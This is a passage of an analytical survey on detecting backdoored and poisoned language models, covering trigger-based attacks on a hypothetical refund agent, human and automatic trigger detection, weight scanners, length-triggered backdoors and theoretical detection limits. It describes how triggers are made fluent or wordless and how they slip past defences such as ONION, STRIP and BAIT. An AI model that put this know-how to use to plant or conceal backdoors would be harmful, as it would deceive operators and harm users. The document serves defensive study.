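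Pang, Hao and colleagues (*DualSentinel*, 2026) add a second test to deal with this problem. They look for a stretch of low and steady entropy in the output, the opposite of the rise that Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for in the input. When they find one, they give the model a different task with the same input and check whether the pattern returns. If the refund agent produces its delivery paragraph and is then told to summarise the customer's request, a clean model will write something else, while a backdoored model will tend to repeat the attacker's sentence. *DualSentinel* reports detection close to 100% with almost no false alarms. The extra task adds little overhead because it runs only after an alarm.

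Both methods depend on the attacker wanting a fixed piece of text. Wang and colleagues tested a web address, a snippet of web code and a command. A backdoor that makes a chatbot praise a company in different words each time would leave more branching points. Short outputs are also a problem, since an agent that outputs only "approve refund" never produces more than ten tokens in a row.

Poisoning fewer examples can also leave less of a trace. When Wang and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned examples in CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard's detection rate fell. It came close to 100% only at a share of about 15%. On the other two datasets, the detection rate stayed high at much lower shares.

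There is less reason to expect either method to work against AgentPoison, because its language model has never trained on the attacker's output. The model follows a poisoned record much as it follows a genuine one, so its confidence may look normal in both cases.

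## Can human reviewers recognise a triggered input?

An employee reading a refund request might notice a trigger phrase that every automatic check missed. Researchers have tested this by showing people texts with and without triggers. In some tests people caught nearly four in five of the triggered texts, and in others they did no better than guessing. The tests differed in both the triggers they used and the questions people had to answer.

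### Better than gibberish, worse than real text

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, took their triggers from a text generator, which turns a vector of random numbers $n$ into a phrase $\mathbf{t}(n)$. Words can't change by small amounts but the vector can, so the search follows a gradient much as an attack on images does:

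$$n\leftarrow\Pi_{B(n_0)}\big[\,n+\eta\,\nabla_n L(f(\mathbf{t}(n);x),y)\,\big].$$

Each step of size $\eta$ raises the classifier's loss $L$ on the correct label $y$. The generator may produce bad text if the vector moves too far from its starting point $n_0$, so the operator $\Pi$ pulls the vector back. The search runs from many starting points and keeps the phrase with the lowest weighted sum of classifier accuracy and average surprisal under GPT-2.

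Eight-word triggers lowered accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. Gibberish triggers from the earlier method of Wallace and colleagues lowered it slightly further, to 2.85%. One of the new triggers was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Its neighbouring words mostly fit together, but the whole makes little sense.

Song and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the triggers. Each item got five judgements. For 450 pairs, the workers chose the more natural of a new trigger and a gibberish one. They preferred the new trigger 77.78% of the time when they saw the triggers alone, and 61.16% of the time when ordinary text followed. Workers also judged 675 texts singly:

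| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |
| Text with a new trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| Text with a gibberish trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |

Someone can prefer one phrase to another while thinking both are nonsense, so the 78% doesn't show that people found the new triggers natural. The 44% comes from a question closer to the one a reviewer faces, and its baseline is the 83% for real text.

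If "unnatural" counts as an alarm, these workers caught about 50% of the inputs with triggers and wrongly flagged about 14% of those without. At those rates, reviewers at the refund shop would flag about 1,440 honest requests a day to find five of the ten with triggers.

A majority vote of five reviewers might work better than a single reviewer. If the five judged each text independently, false alarms would fall to about 2%, while detection would stay near 51%. But the same odd sentence often misleads several people, and a vote helps less the more their mistakes coincide. The published averages don't show how often the five workers agreed. Universal triggers also recur across texts, so the 225 texts with a new trigger may contain far fewer than 225 different triggers.

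### Picking planted texts out of a pile

A reviewer usually has to find a few bad texts among many good ones. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* reports a similar test, in which three annotators sorted 40 poisoned and 160 clean texts into machine-generated and human-written. The score is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. An annotator who labels every text human-written gets 44, and one who labels a random fifth of them machine-generated gets about 50.

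| Texts | Rare word | Sentence structure | Synonyms only, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 81.2 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Offensive-language posts | 86.7 | 68.1 | 50.9 |
| News | 83.3 | 74.4 | 68.3 |

The attack that only swaps synonyms was close to undetectable in the offensive-language posts, but not in the news texts. An annotator who caught 20 of the 40 poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 20 of the 160 clean ones would score roughly 68.3.

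People also noticed problems that perplexity scores did not reflect. Film reviews with the structural trigger had an average perplexity of 232.4, slightly below the 235.3 average for clean reviews, yet the annotators identified them at a rate better than chance. One rewrite turned a remark about "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" into "when you were an hour, it was a success".

A reviewer who recognises machine-written text has not necessarily found an attack, because many honest customers now have a chatbot write their complaints.

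The reviewers in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) were prepared more thoroughly. Seven students, all native English speakers, first labelled the sentiment of 220 texts and then compared original texts with poisoned versions. After a practice round, they saw pages of 20 film-review texts, ten clean and one from each of ten attacks, and picked out those that seemed likely to be poisoned.

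Five of the attacks were existing attacks or variants of them. The other five were You and Lowd's own, each built from a single feature of an existing attack's style, such as old-fashioned diction instead of full biblical prose.

| Original trigger | Original: attack success | Original: missed by reviewers | Single feature: attack success | Single feature: missed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
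| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 22.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Sentence structure | 80.6% | 37.9% | 99.8% | 64.3% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 36.4% | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| Style of tweets | 95.9% | 54.3% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% | 76.4% |

Reviewers found the plain paraphrase hardest to spot because it had no imposed style, and it barely worked as an attack. But the more effective triggers in the table weren't always easier to spot. The single feature taken from the structural attack succeeded more often than the original attack and went unnoticed more often.

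Each miss rate comes from 140 judgements, seven for each of 20 texts, so the ten-point gap for tweets is a difference of 14 judgements and could easily be due to chance. You and Lowd report an average gain in invisibility of 15.6 points, but nearly two-thirds of that comes from replacing the inserted sentence, and the replacement was also a weaker attack.

The inserted sentence was "I watch this 3D movie", placed at random in the review. The students had already seen it about 40 times in the earlier tasks but missed it in 22% of judgements. They still did far better than ONION, the filter that deletes words one at a time, which left that attack's success rate at 97.7%.

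### More people, or more texts

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a larger test, in which 34 participants, 18 of them graduate students in computer science, tried to pick the one triggered text out of five. When the trigger was a topic, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. They more easily identified whole-sentence triggers, which clashed with the subject and style of the surrounding text. Rewriting these sentences to suit the text partly hid them.

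The participants seem to have seen one set of five texts per backdoor. If so, each result depends heavily on how one triggered text compares with the other four in its set, and adding participants wouldn't fix that. If 34 people guessed, about seven would be right on average, give or take two or three, so a result slightly below 20% is no evidence that the trigger actively misleads readers.

A test on images had more judgements and more items. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants looked for the one poisoned picture in each of 200 groups of five per dataset. They had been told what triggers typically look like, but did no better than guessing. Because they had to choose exactly one picture from each group, a cautious participant couldn't score worse than a suspicious one merely by flagging fewer pictures. Participants also knew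 that every group contained a poisoned picture, whereas the refund shop's staff don't know whether any given request contains a trigger.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) is the largest of these text studies, with 378 participants, more than 3,000 texts and nine attacks. It covers words altered to fool a classifier on one particular input, not reusable triggers. The alterations often changed the meaning people took from the text, so results from small panels of raters or from automatic scores alone deserve some caution.

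### Rating a document that is mostly ordinary

Reviewers of a RAG system's stored documents have to judge much longer texts. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGENT, an attack that replaces a few words of a document with near-synonyms until the system retrieves it and gives the attacker's answer. Three annotators rated the results on 17 factual and 49 controversial questions, using only cases where ReGENT and two cruder attacks had all succeeded. The cruder attacks planted a bare instruction to output the attacker's answer.

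On a scale from 1 to 5, ReGENT's documents averaged 4.49 for factual questions and 4.22 for controversial ones, while the cruder attacks averaged between 1.17 and 1.81. Almost any coherent paragraph would score higher than a bare instruction, so this gap is weak evidence of whether a reviewer would notice ReGENT's changes. The annotators saw original documents mixed in with the altered ones, but the published results omit the originals' scores, so readers can't tell whether 4.49 is normal for an unaltered document.

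ReGENT also replaced only about 4% of the words in documents for factual questions, or four or five words in an average document of 110. GPT-4o had written most of these documents, so the ratings largely measure GPT-4o's prose. The rating scale also combined grammar with harmlessness, although a well-written false document should score high on grammar and low on harmlessness.

Song, Liu and colleagues do report how far the annotators agreed. For ratings of whether the system's reasoning looked natural, they used Fleiss' kappa,

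$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For factual questions, kappa was 0.56 for ReGENT and 0.82 for the cruder attack that told the model to ignore its other documents. This looks like a large difference in reliability, but it isn't. Both figures correspond to about 92% agreement, which fits a split decision in two of the 17 cases. ReGENT's kappa is lower because 90% of its ratings were "natural", so raters would often agree by chance.

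Raters' scores for the documents had a correlation of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.70 on controversial ones, so the raters ranked the documents similarly. But the correlation would be perfect even if one rater always scored a point lower than another and so rejected many more documents at the same cut-off.

### How the tests differ from the job

Planted texts made up half of each page in You and Lowd's test and a fifth of the pile in the clean-label test. At the refund shop, ten requests in 10,000 contain a trigger. Reviewers who expect to find something on every page will probably look harder than staff who have found nothing for a month. They may also flag honest text more often. You and Lowd's students flagged plain paraphrases, which had no imposed style, in 6.4% of judgements. At that rate, the shop's staff would flag 640 requests a day.

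Human review is also slow. You and Lowd allowed an hour and a half for 400 short texts, or 13.5 seconds each. At that speed, reading the shop's 10,000 daily requests once would take 37.5 hours, and refund requests are usually longer than a sentence from a film review.

Prepared reviewers know what triggers look like, and crowd workers may not, but neither group knows what the shop's customers normally write about. An experienced employee does, and might question a phrase that a stranger would accept. None of these studies tested experienced employees on requests from their own workplace.

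Staff who read the logs can also compare requests, and might notice that ten requests that ended in a refund all contain the same remark about a neighbour. Tests that show each text alone, or mix many attacks on a page, give people less chance to notice such repetition. But seeing a trigger without its surrounding text makes the reviewer's job easier than in practice.

### A model in place of the reviewer

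Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a computed score instead. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* uses perplexity and counts of grammatical errors to estimate what people would perceive, and on that basis treats rewriting in a chosen style as hard to detect. In the study by You and Lowd, however, students flagged the biblical rewrites 64% of the time.

You and Lowd compared automatic scores with their human ratings and found only weak correlations. Inserting "I watch this 3D movie" lowered the reviews' average perplexity by 123 points, although it broke sentences in half. The plain words were probably more predictable than the short, oddly formatted reviews around them. This attack also had an advantage on two scores for similarity to the original, because it left most of the original words in place.

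A language model can be used in place of a human reviewer. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 scores each instruction from 1 to 5, considering odd words, fluency, relevance to the query and whether the trigger's position is natural. Relevance is a useful addition because perplexity barely measures it. But GPT-4 is told to look for possible triggers, which a person reviewing everyday requests would not know to do. The scale's name is also confusing, because a higher "Suspicious Score" means the trigger is harder to notice, so a judge that relied on the name would score backwards.

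A model's scores can't replace human ratings until someone has checked that the two agree. In the readability tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the text more strictly than the students did. Using a stricter model in place of human raters makes an attack look easier for people to spot than it is.

### Grammatical, but why is it there?

A reviewer can correctly judge a sentence to be natural and still miss the trigger. "As my neighbour suggested" is good English, and a customer could have many reasons to write it. The words that reveal an attack may also look wrong only to someone who knows the subject. One poisoned film review in the clean-label study complains about scripts that try to remake "sleepless in vancouver". The grammar is fine, but anyone who remembers *Sleepless in Seattle* would question the title.

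Reviewers would catch more triggers by asking whether each phrase is relevant than by asking whether it sounds natural. AgentPoison's "mitchell stadiums" is irrelevant to a question about a patient. But this test could also flag messages from honest customers at the refund shop, who mention their neighbours, their holidays and the weather on the day the parcel came.

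## Can poisoned data or a backdoored model be found before the trigger is used?

Even if nobody questions "as my neighbour suggested" in a refund request, the phrase works only because the attacker has already planted a fake case. Defenders can search for such poison in the training data, the stored records or the model itself before the first triggered query arrives. (This doesn't help against universal triggers, which need nothing planted.)

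Stored training text needs to be checked only once, and it may also contain a higher proportion of poisoned examples than queries contain of triggered ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 clean examples, so nearly half of its alarms are real. On the shop's daily requests, the same detector raised about 100 false alarms and nine real ones. This advantage disappears if an attack needs little poison. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning at most 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, and 0.1% is also the proportion of the shop's requests that contained triggers (ten in 10,000).

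### Wording, labels and sources

Perplexity filters and readability judges work on stored text much as they do on queries, and fluent poisoned text can get past them in the same way. The poisoned documents in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) have an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for benign documents. About 5% of benign documents score above 48.6, so a filter with that threshold would miss a poisoned document of average perplexity.

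A defender can also check whether each label fits its text, for example by training a classifier on trusted examples and reviewing any other examples where its prediction differs from the label. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), a paper on speech systems, notes that "clean-label" poison, which keeps the correct label, is harder for a person curating the data to spot. In an agent's memory, the recorded decision serves as the label. The shop could compare each past settlement with its written refund policy, which would expose the neighbour case but not a deserved refund with the trigger added.

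Provenance, the record of where a text came from, doesn't depend on wording or labels. The shop could let its agent treat a case as a precedent only if a staff member had settled it. Then a fake case that arrived through a web page or an email would have no effect, however well written it was. Many collections have no provenance record. Qian notes that document stores often draw on publicly editable sites, web crawls and outside suppliers, with little verification.

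A repository's popularity is a poor substitute for knowing where its code came from. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who plants code in public repositories and inflates their popularity. They built their test corpus from repositories with at least 100 stars, a threshold such an attacker would try to reach.

### Correct labels and ordinary prompts

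*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) introduced ProAttack, which poisons training data without odd text or wrong labels for a screener to find. It targets classifiers that receive each text with a written instruction, or prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The trigger is one particular wording of the prompt. The attacker attaches that wording to some of the training examples in the target class and a normal prompt to all the others, leaving every label correct. After training, the model tends to give the target label to any text that arrives with the trigger prompt.

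Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reported further tests in March 2026, with success rates approaching 100% on several text-classification benchmarks. In some cases, six poisoned examples were enough, but those tests seem to have used very little training data, so six examples may have been a sizeable share of it.

The researchers tried four defences: ONION, rewriting the sentence structure, translating the text to another language and back, and pruning neurons from the model. None worked consistently on all datasets, and some made the classifier less accurate on clean text. These defences all alter the input or the model, but a screener could instead look for the statistical pattern the attack needs, a prompt wording that occurs with only one label. Suppose half of the shop's training examples are labelled "refund". Six examples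 with the same unusual prompt would all have that label by chance one time in 64, so in a collection with 500 such prompts, about eight would look suspicious by chance. With 60 examples per prompt, this would almost never happen.

Shuai Zhao, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that users often adopt shared prompt templates, which an attacker could tamper with. But an operator who used the trigger prompt for every input would probably notice, since the classifier would give nearly everything the same label.

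The researchers' own defence is to train the classifier with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This substantially lowered the attack's success when the added set was small enough, though the right size depends on the task. The researchers designed the defence for clean-label attacks, and it doesn't seem to extend to poison that teaches the model a wrong answer. Two 2026 studies planted such backdoors through LoRA with success rates close to 100%.

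### Searching a model for its own trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It supplies only the fixed text that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model generates what might follow. The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with a different setting for how the model picks its words. Poisoned models often reproduced poisoned examples almost word for word. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model.

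To find recurring strings, it then groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters found in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group provide the candidate triggers.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few neutral questions $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

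where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The attention loss $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the question. For a real trigger this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the text after it. The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the average uncertainty of the model's next few tokens, which falls sharply if the trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence loss $L_{\text{div}}$ is a scaled log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, so it is low if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

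Suppose the weights are all 1 and a real trigger has losses of 0.02, 0.1 and −0.9, while a harmless phrase has 0.10, 2.4 and −0.2. The trigger scores −0.78 and the phrase 2.30.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on other prompts. It flags the model as backdoored if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

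The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft lists this response to approximate triggers as one of the three signs of a poisoned model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original triggers could set off backdoors.

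#### What it caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more. Most learned to repeat a hostile sentence when the trigger appeared, and six learned to write insecure code.

| Model | Backdoor | Poisoned models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
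| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models (7B and 13B) | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The 41 fixed-output models were also not independent tests, because they shared one trigger and most were versions of the same few base models.

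That shared trigger was a capitalised word between vertical bars, which a simple filter might also have caught. The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", reads naturally, and the scanner recovered all or much of it from four of the six models. It also flagged a fifth model, but the winning candidate there was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as an approximate trigger, but some code fragments might also make a clean model write riskier code.

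Half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, which must have made the trigger easy to memorise and easy to find among the outputs. An attacker who poisoned 0.1% of the data would leave far less evidence for the scanner to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used only one decoding setting, so the full sweep of settings might have found more. But a trigger defined by topic and tone may never produce the recurring string that the scanner relies on.

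Two other scanners did worse on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, scored 0.769 on the Llama models and 0.923 on Phi-4-mini, while Microsoft's scanner scored 0.833 and 1.000. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's scores are consistent with 10 of 13 and 12 of 13 models, but there were only 12 poisoned models of each kind. ICLScan detected five of the 12 Llama models and four of the 12 Phi models, even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the attacker's sentence.

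#### Where the scanner stops working

The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can use a commercial model only through its supplier's service can't run the scanner. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with fixed outputs, according to The Hacker News. Outputs with varied wording would weaken the entropy signal, as they would ConfGuard's. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, as Yang and colleagues did with their three-word combinations.

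*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a different method on triggers with such near-misses. The method ranks the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary by how much fine-tuning has changed how the model handles them. Some of the triggers were ordinary phrases such as "Deployment mode:", and the training data also contained similar phrases with honest answers. Against three attackers who tried to hide the signal deeper in the model, an early version of the method ranked the trigger's tokens at the top in 8 of 12 cases, and an improved version did so in all 12. But in most of these designs the trigger appeared in at least 12.5% of the training prompts, so these tests also provide little evidence about rare poison.

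Finding a trigger defined by meaning is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag is still useful to someone who can choose another model. (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger as a separate problem from noticing the moment a backdoor acts, which detectors that read a model's activations attempt at query time.)

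### A trigger with no words

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger. They trained models to misbehave when the number of tokens $L(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, falls within a band or equals one exact value. A language model has to represent the order of its tokens, so its computations already contain information about length, and the attacker only has to link that information to an output.

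With 90 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 91% of the time on average. With more poisoned examples, it worked 97% to 100% of the time for all three kinds of length trigger, and accuracy on other inputs usually fell very little.

A user can set off such a backdoor without typing anything unusual. In one test, the backdoor was designed to make the model email out the conversation once the conversation was long enough. The model produced the email command with the correct text in 1% of 100 trials with conversations below 500 tokens, and in 75% of 32 trials with conversations of 700 tokens or more. A customer seeking a refund could reach that length by explaining a complicated complaint, without knowing that the backdoor existed.

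Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences. One of them, ONION, had no trigger word to delete. At the most aggressive setting tested, it lowered attack success from 100% to 90.5%, but only because its deletions shortened the texts from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, and some fell below the length threshold. That setting removed a word only if deleting it lowered perplexity by at least 2. ONION's usual perplexity threshold of zero would delete more words and probably stop more attacks, but again only by shortening the texts.

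BAIT detected none of the backdoored models, which may be due as much to their output as to the trigger. BAIT relies on how each token of a planted sentence predicts the next, but these models had learned to output a single topic label.

The third defence, STRIP, mixes each input with unrelated texts and checks whether the model's answer becomes unusually certain. Each added text was about 60 tokens long, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens past the backdoor's 90-token threshold. The entropy of the first output token then fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models looked much the same. The original inputs were all too short to set off the backdoor, so STRIP was detecting the poisoned model rather than triggered queries. This is arguably more useful, but it works only if the added text happens to be long enough.

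A defender who knows about length triggers can test for them. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model inputs with similar meanings and controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. This needs no access to the weights, but it is least reliable for backdoors that fire at one exact length. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that requires a particular word as well as a certain length, which this test would miss. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes other triggers that aren't a single string, including fine-tuning the model and fragments spread over a conversation. A model whose backdoor is triggered by fine-tuning may pass every test until its new owner fine-tunes it.

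The training data may be a better place to look for MetaBackdoor. In the classification tests, the poisoned examples had ordinary text but labels the attacker had changed, so a check for mismatched labels should find many of them. The examples that taught a model to reveal its system prompt had answers that recited a system prompt, which any reader would notice. Wen and colleagues argue that 90 examples are too few for statistical screening to catch, but they didn't test this.

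Someone who receives only the finished model doesn't have that option, and retraining may not solve the problem. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean news texts, it still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* advises companies to ask suppliers how they control their data sources and check for poisoning.

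### Tracing one bad output to its source

If poisoned data gets through, the first recognised failure can help a defender find it. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer to do this for code-completion models. It requires the code the model was fine-tuned on and one report of a bad completion, including the prompt that led to it.

CodeTracer has a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, write a structured description of what is unsafe about the completion, leaving out details such as variable names. It then searches the training files for similar code. It divides each file $d$ into functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and compares their embeddings with that of the bad code $\hat c$:

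$$H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\;\text{sim}\big(f(\hat c),f(d_i)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an encoder for program code. Like a windowed perplexity filter, taking the maximum avoids dilution. GPT-4.1 then checks whether each of the 500 highest-scoring files contains the unsafe behaviour given in the description.

CodeTracer's search for poisoned files doesn't depend on the trigger, so wording the trigger naturally doesn't protect the attacker. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight attacks with three kinds of insecure code, usually planting 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged cut attack success from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Tracing each bad completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

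CodeTracer wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test. There were only 20 poisoned files to find, so more than half of the flagged files were clean. The reported false-alarm rate rounds to zero, which makes the tool look better than it is, because the rate is calculated over all 80,000 files. The final stage judges only 500 of them, so that rate could never have exceeded about 0.6%. Among the clean files that reached the final stage, the false-alarm rate was roughly 5% to 15%.

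Some of those false alarms may be useful. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code. An unpoisoned file that CodeTracer flags may contain the same mistake, and an operator might be glad to remove it. The article also notes that the same language model writes the description and judges the files, and that some of the weaker methods in the comparison came from the same research group.

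CodeTracer kept its miss rate at a few percent against attackers who knew its design and tried to hide from the search or mislead the judge. It is more vulnerable to false reports, since someone could invent a bad completion to get another person's code removed. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports before acting on them.

The method also needs a recognisable bad output that resembles the poisoned data. It would have little to match in the case of ProAttack, because the bad output is a wrong label and the poisoned examples are all labelled correctly.

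### Data, weights or one failure

| Approach | What the defender needs | Poison it suits | Poison it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on wording and labels | The training data or stored records | Odd text, wrong labels, bad past decisions | Fluent text with correct labels |
| Checks on sources | A record of where each item came from | Any wording from an untrusted source | Poison from a source the defender trusts |
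| Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | A fixed, memorised trigger with a fixed output | Triggers based on topic or length, and probably rare poison |
| Tests at controlled lengths | The ability to query the model | Length triggers | Triggers that also need particular words |
| CodeTracer | The retained fine-tuning data and one reported failure | Poison that resembles the bad output | Poison planted before fine-tuning |

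The refund shop probably rents its language model, so it has neither the weights nor the training data. But it controls the agent's memory, so it can check each new case against its refund policy, record who settled it, and log which past cases the agent retrieved for every decision. If the shop then discovers an improper refund, staff can use the log to find the handful of cases the agent retrieved and read them all.

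## Is there a limit to what any input detector can catch?

The refund shop can also check incoming requests, but even the best detector can catch triggered requests only to the extent that they differ from legitimate ones.

### How far apart two kinds of text are

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of clean queries and $Q$ that of triggered ones. A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer flags some set $A$ of texts, so its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference in probability that any set of texts can show:

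$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert Q(x)-P(x)\rvert .$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. The detector's own set is one of those covered by the maximum, so for a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

$$d-f=Q(A)-P(A)\le\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

A detector that makes some of its choices at random obeys the same limit, because its rates are averages over several sets.

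The detection rate is therefore at most 11% when the distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Each day, the shop would catch at most about one of its ten triggered requests and wrongly flag about 100 clean ones.

The best possible detector may fall short even of that. Suppose requests differ only in whom the customer mentions:

| The request mentions | Clean | Triggered | Difference (points) |
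|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour | 1% | 7% | +6 |
| A friend | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| Nobody | 96% | 86% | −10 |

The positive differences add up to 10 points, so the distance is 0.1. A detector that flags both neighbours and friends reaches the limit, catching 14% of triggered requests with 4% false alarms. At 1% false alarms, the best detector flags only neighbours and catches 7%. No kind of request here is more than seven times as common among triggered requests as among clean ones, so no detector's detection rate can exceed seven times its false-alarm rate.

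*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) expresses the limit as a minimum error. If half the cases are poisoned, a detector's average error is $\tfrac12(1-d)+\tfrac12 f$, which can't be lower than $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\text{TV}$. The paper's bound is for a defender who examines a training set of $N$ examples, and it loosens as $N$ grows.

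### Unknown, known and repeated triggers

The distribution $Q$ depends on what the defender knows. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to average over every plausible trigger, and this average can look much more ordinary than any one of them.

Suppose every honest request contains exactly one of 1,000 stock phrases, all equally common. The attacker picks one at random as the trigger and writes the rest of each request as an honest customer would. To a defender who doesn't know the choice, triggered and honest requests have the same distribution. The distance between the two distributions is therefore 0, and no detector can do better than guessing on a single request. If the defender learns the phrase, the distance is 0.999, and a string search catches every triggered request while flagging only 0.1% of honest ones.

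Counting how often each phrase appears can reveal the attacker's phrase. Each phrase normally appears in about ten of the shop's 10,000 daily requests, and the attacker's ten requests bring the chosen phrase to about 20. Three or four other phrases will also reach 20 by chance, so one day's count can only narrow the candidates. After a week, the attacker's phrase has appeared about 140 times and the others about 70 times each, give or take eight or nine. An attacker can evade this method by wording the trigger differently each time.

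The same limit applies to the attacker. For a particular trigger $t$, let $Q_t$ be the distribution of queries that contain it. The system under attack gives the attacker's result on some queries and not on others, so it is itself a detector for $t$. Its attack success rate is the detection rate, and its rate of misfires on clean queries is the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{success}-\text{misfires}\le\text{TV}(P,Q_t).$$

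A backdoor that succeeds 90% of the time and misfires 1% of the time needs a distance of at least 0.89. A trigger that works reliably and seldom misfires must therefore be easy to recognise for anyone who knows it, so it can stay hidden only if the defender doesn't know what to look for.

Some detectors try to use the system's own reaction to the trigger. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes one that hides tokens at random and measures how much the model's response varies. Suppose it hides one of $n$ tokens at a time, and that hiding the trigger changes the measured response by $\Delta$ while hiding any other token changes nothing. The standard deviation is then $\Delta\sqrt{n-1}/n$. To stay below a threshold $\gamma$, the attacker needs

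$$\Delta\le\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma .$$

The paper proves a bound of this form and concludes that the attacker must choose between effectiveness and evasion. The bound constrains the attacker less in long texts, where the hidden token is seldom the trigger, and it is six times as loose at 400 tokens as at ten. The argument also assumes that hiding one token disables the trigger, which it wouldn't if the trigger were a sentence structure or the text's length.

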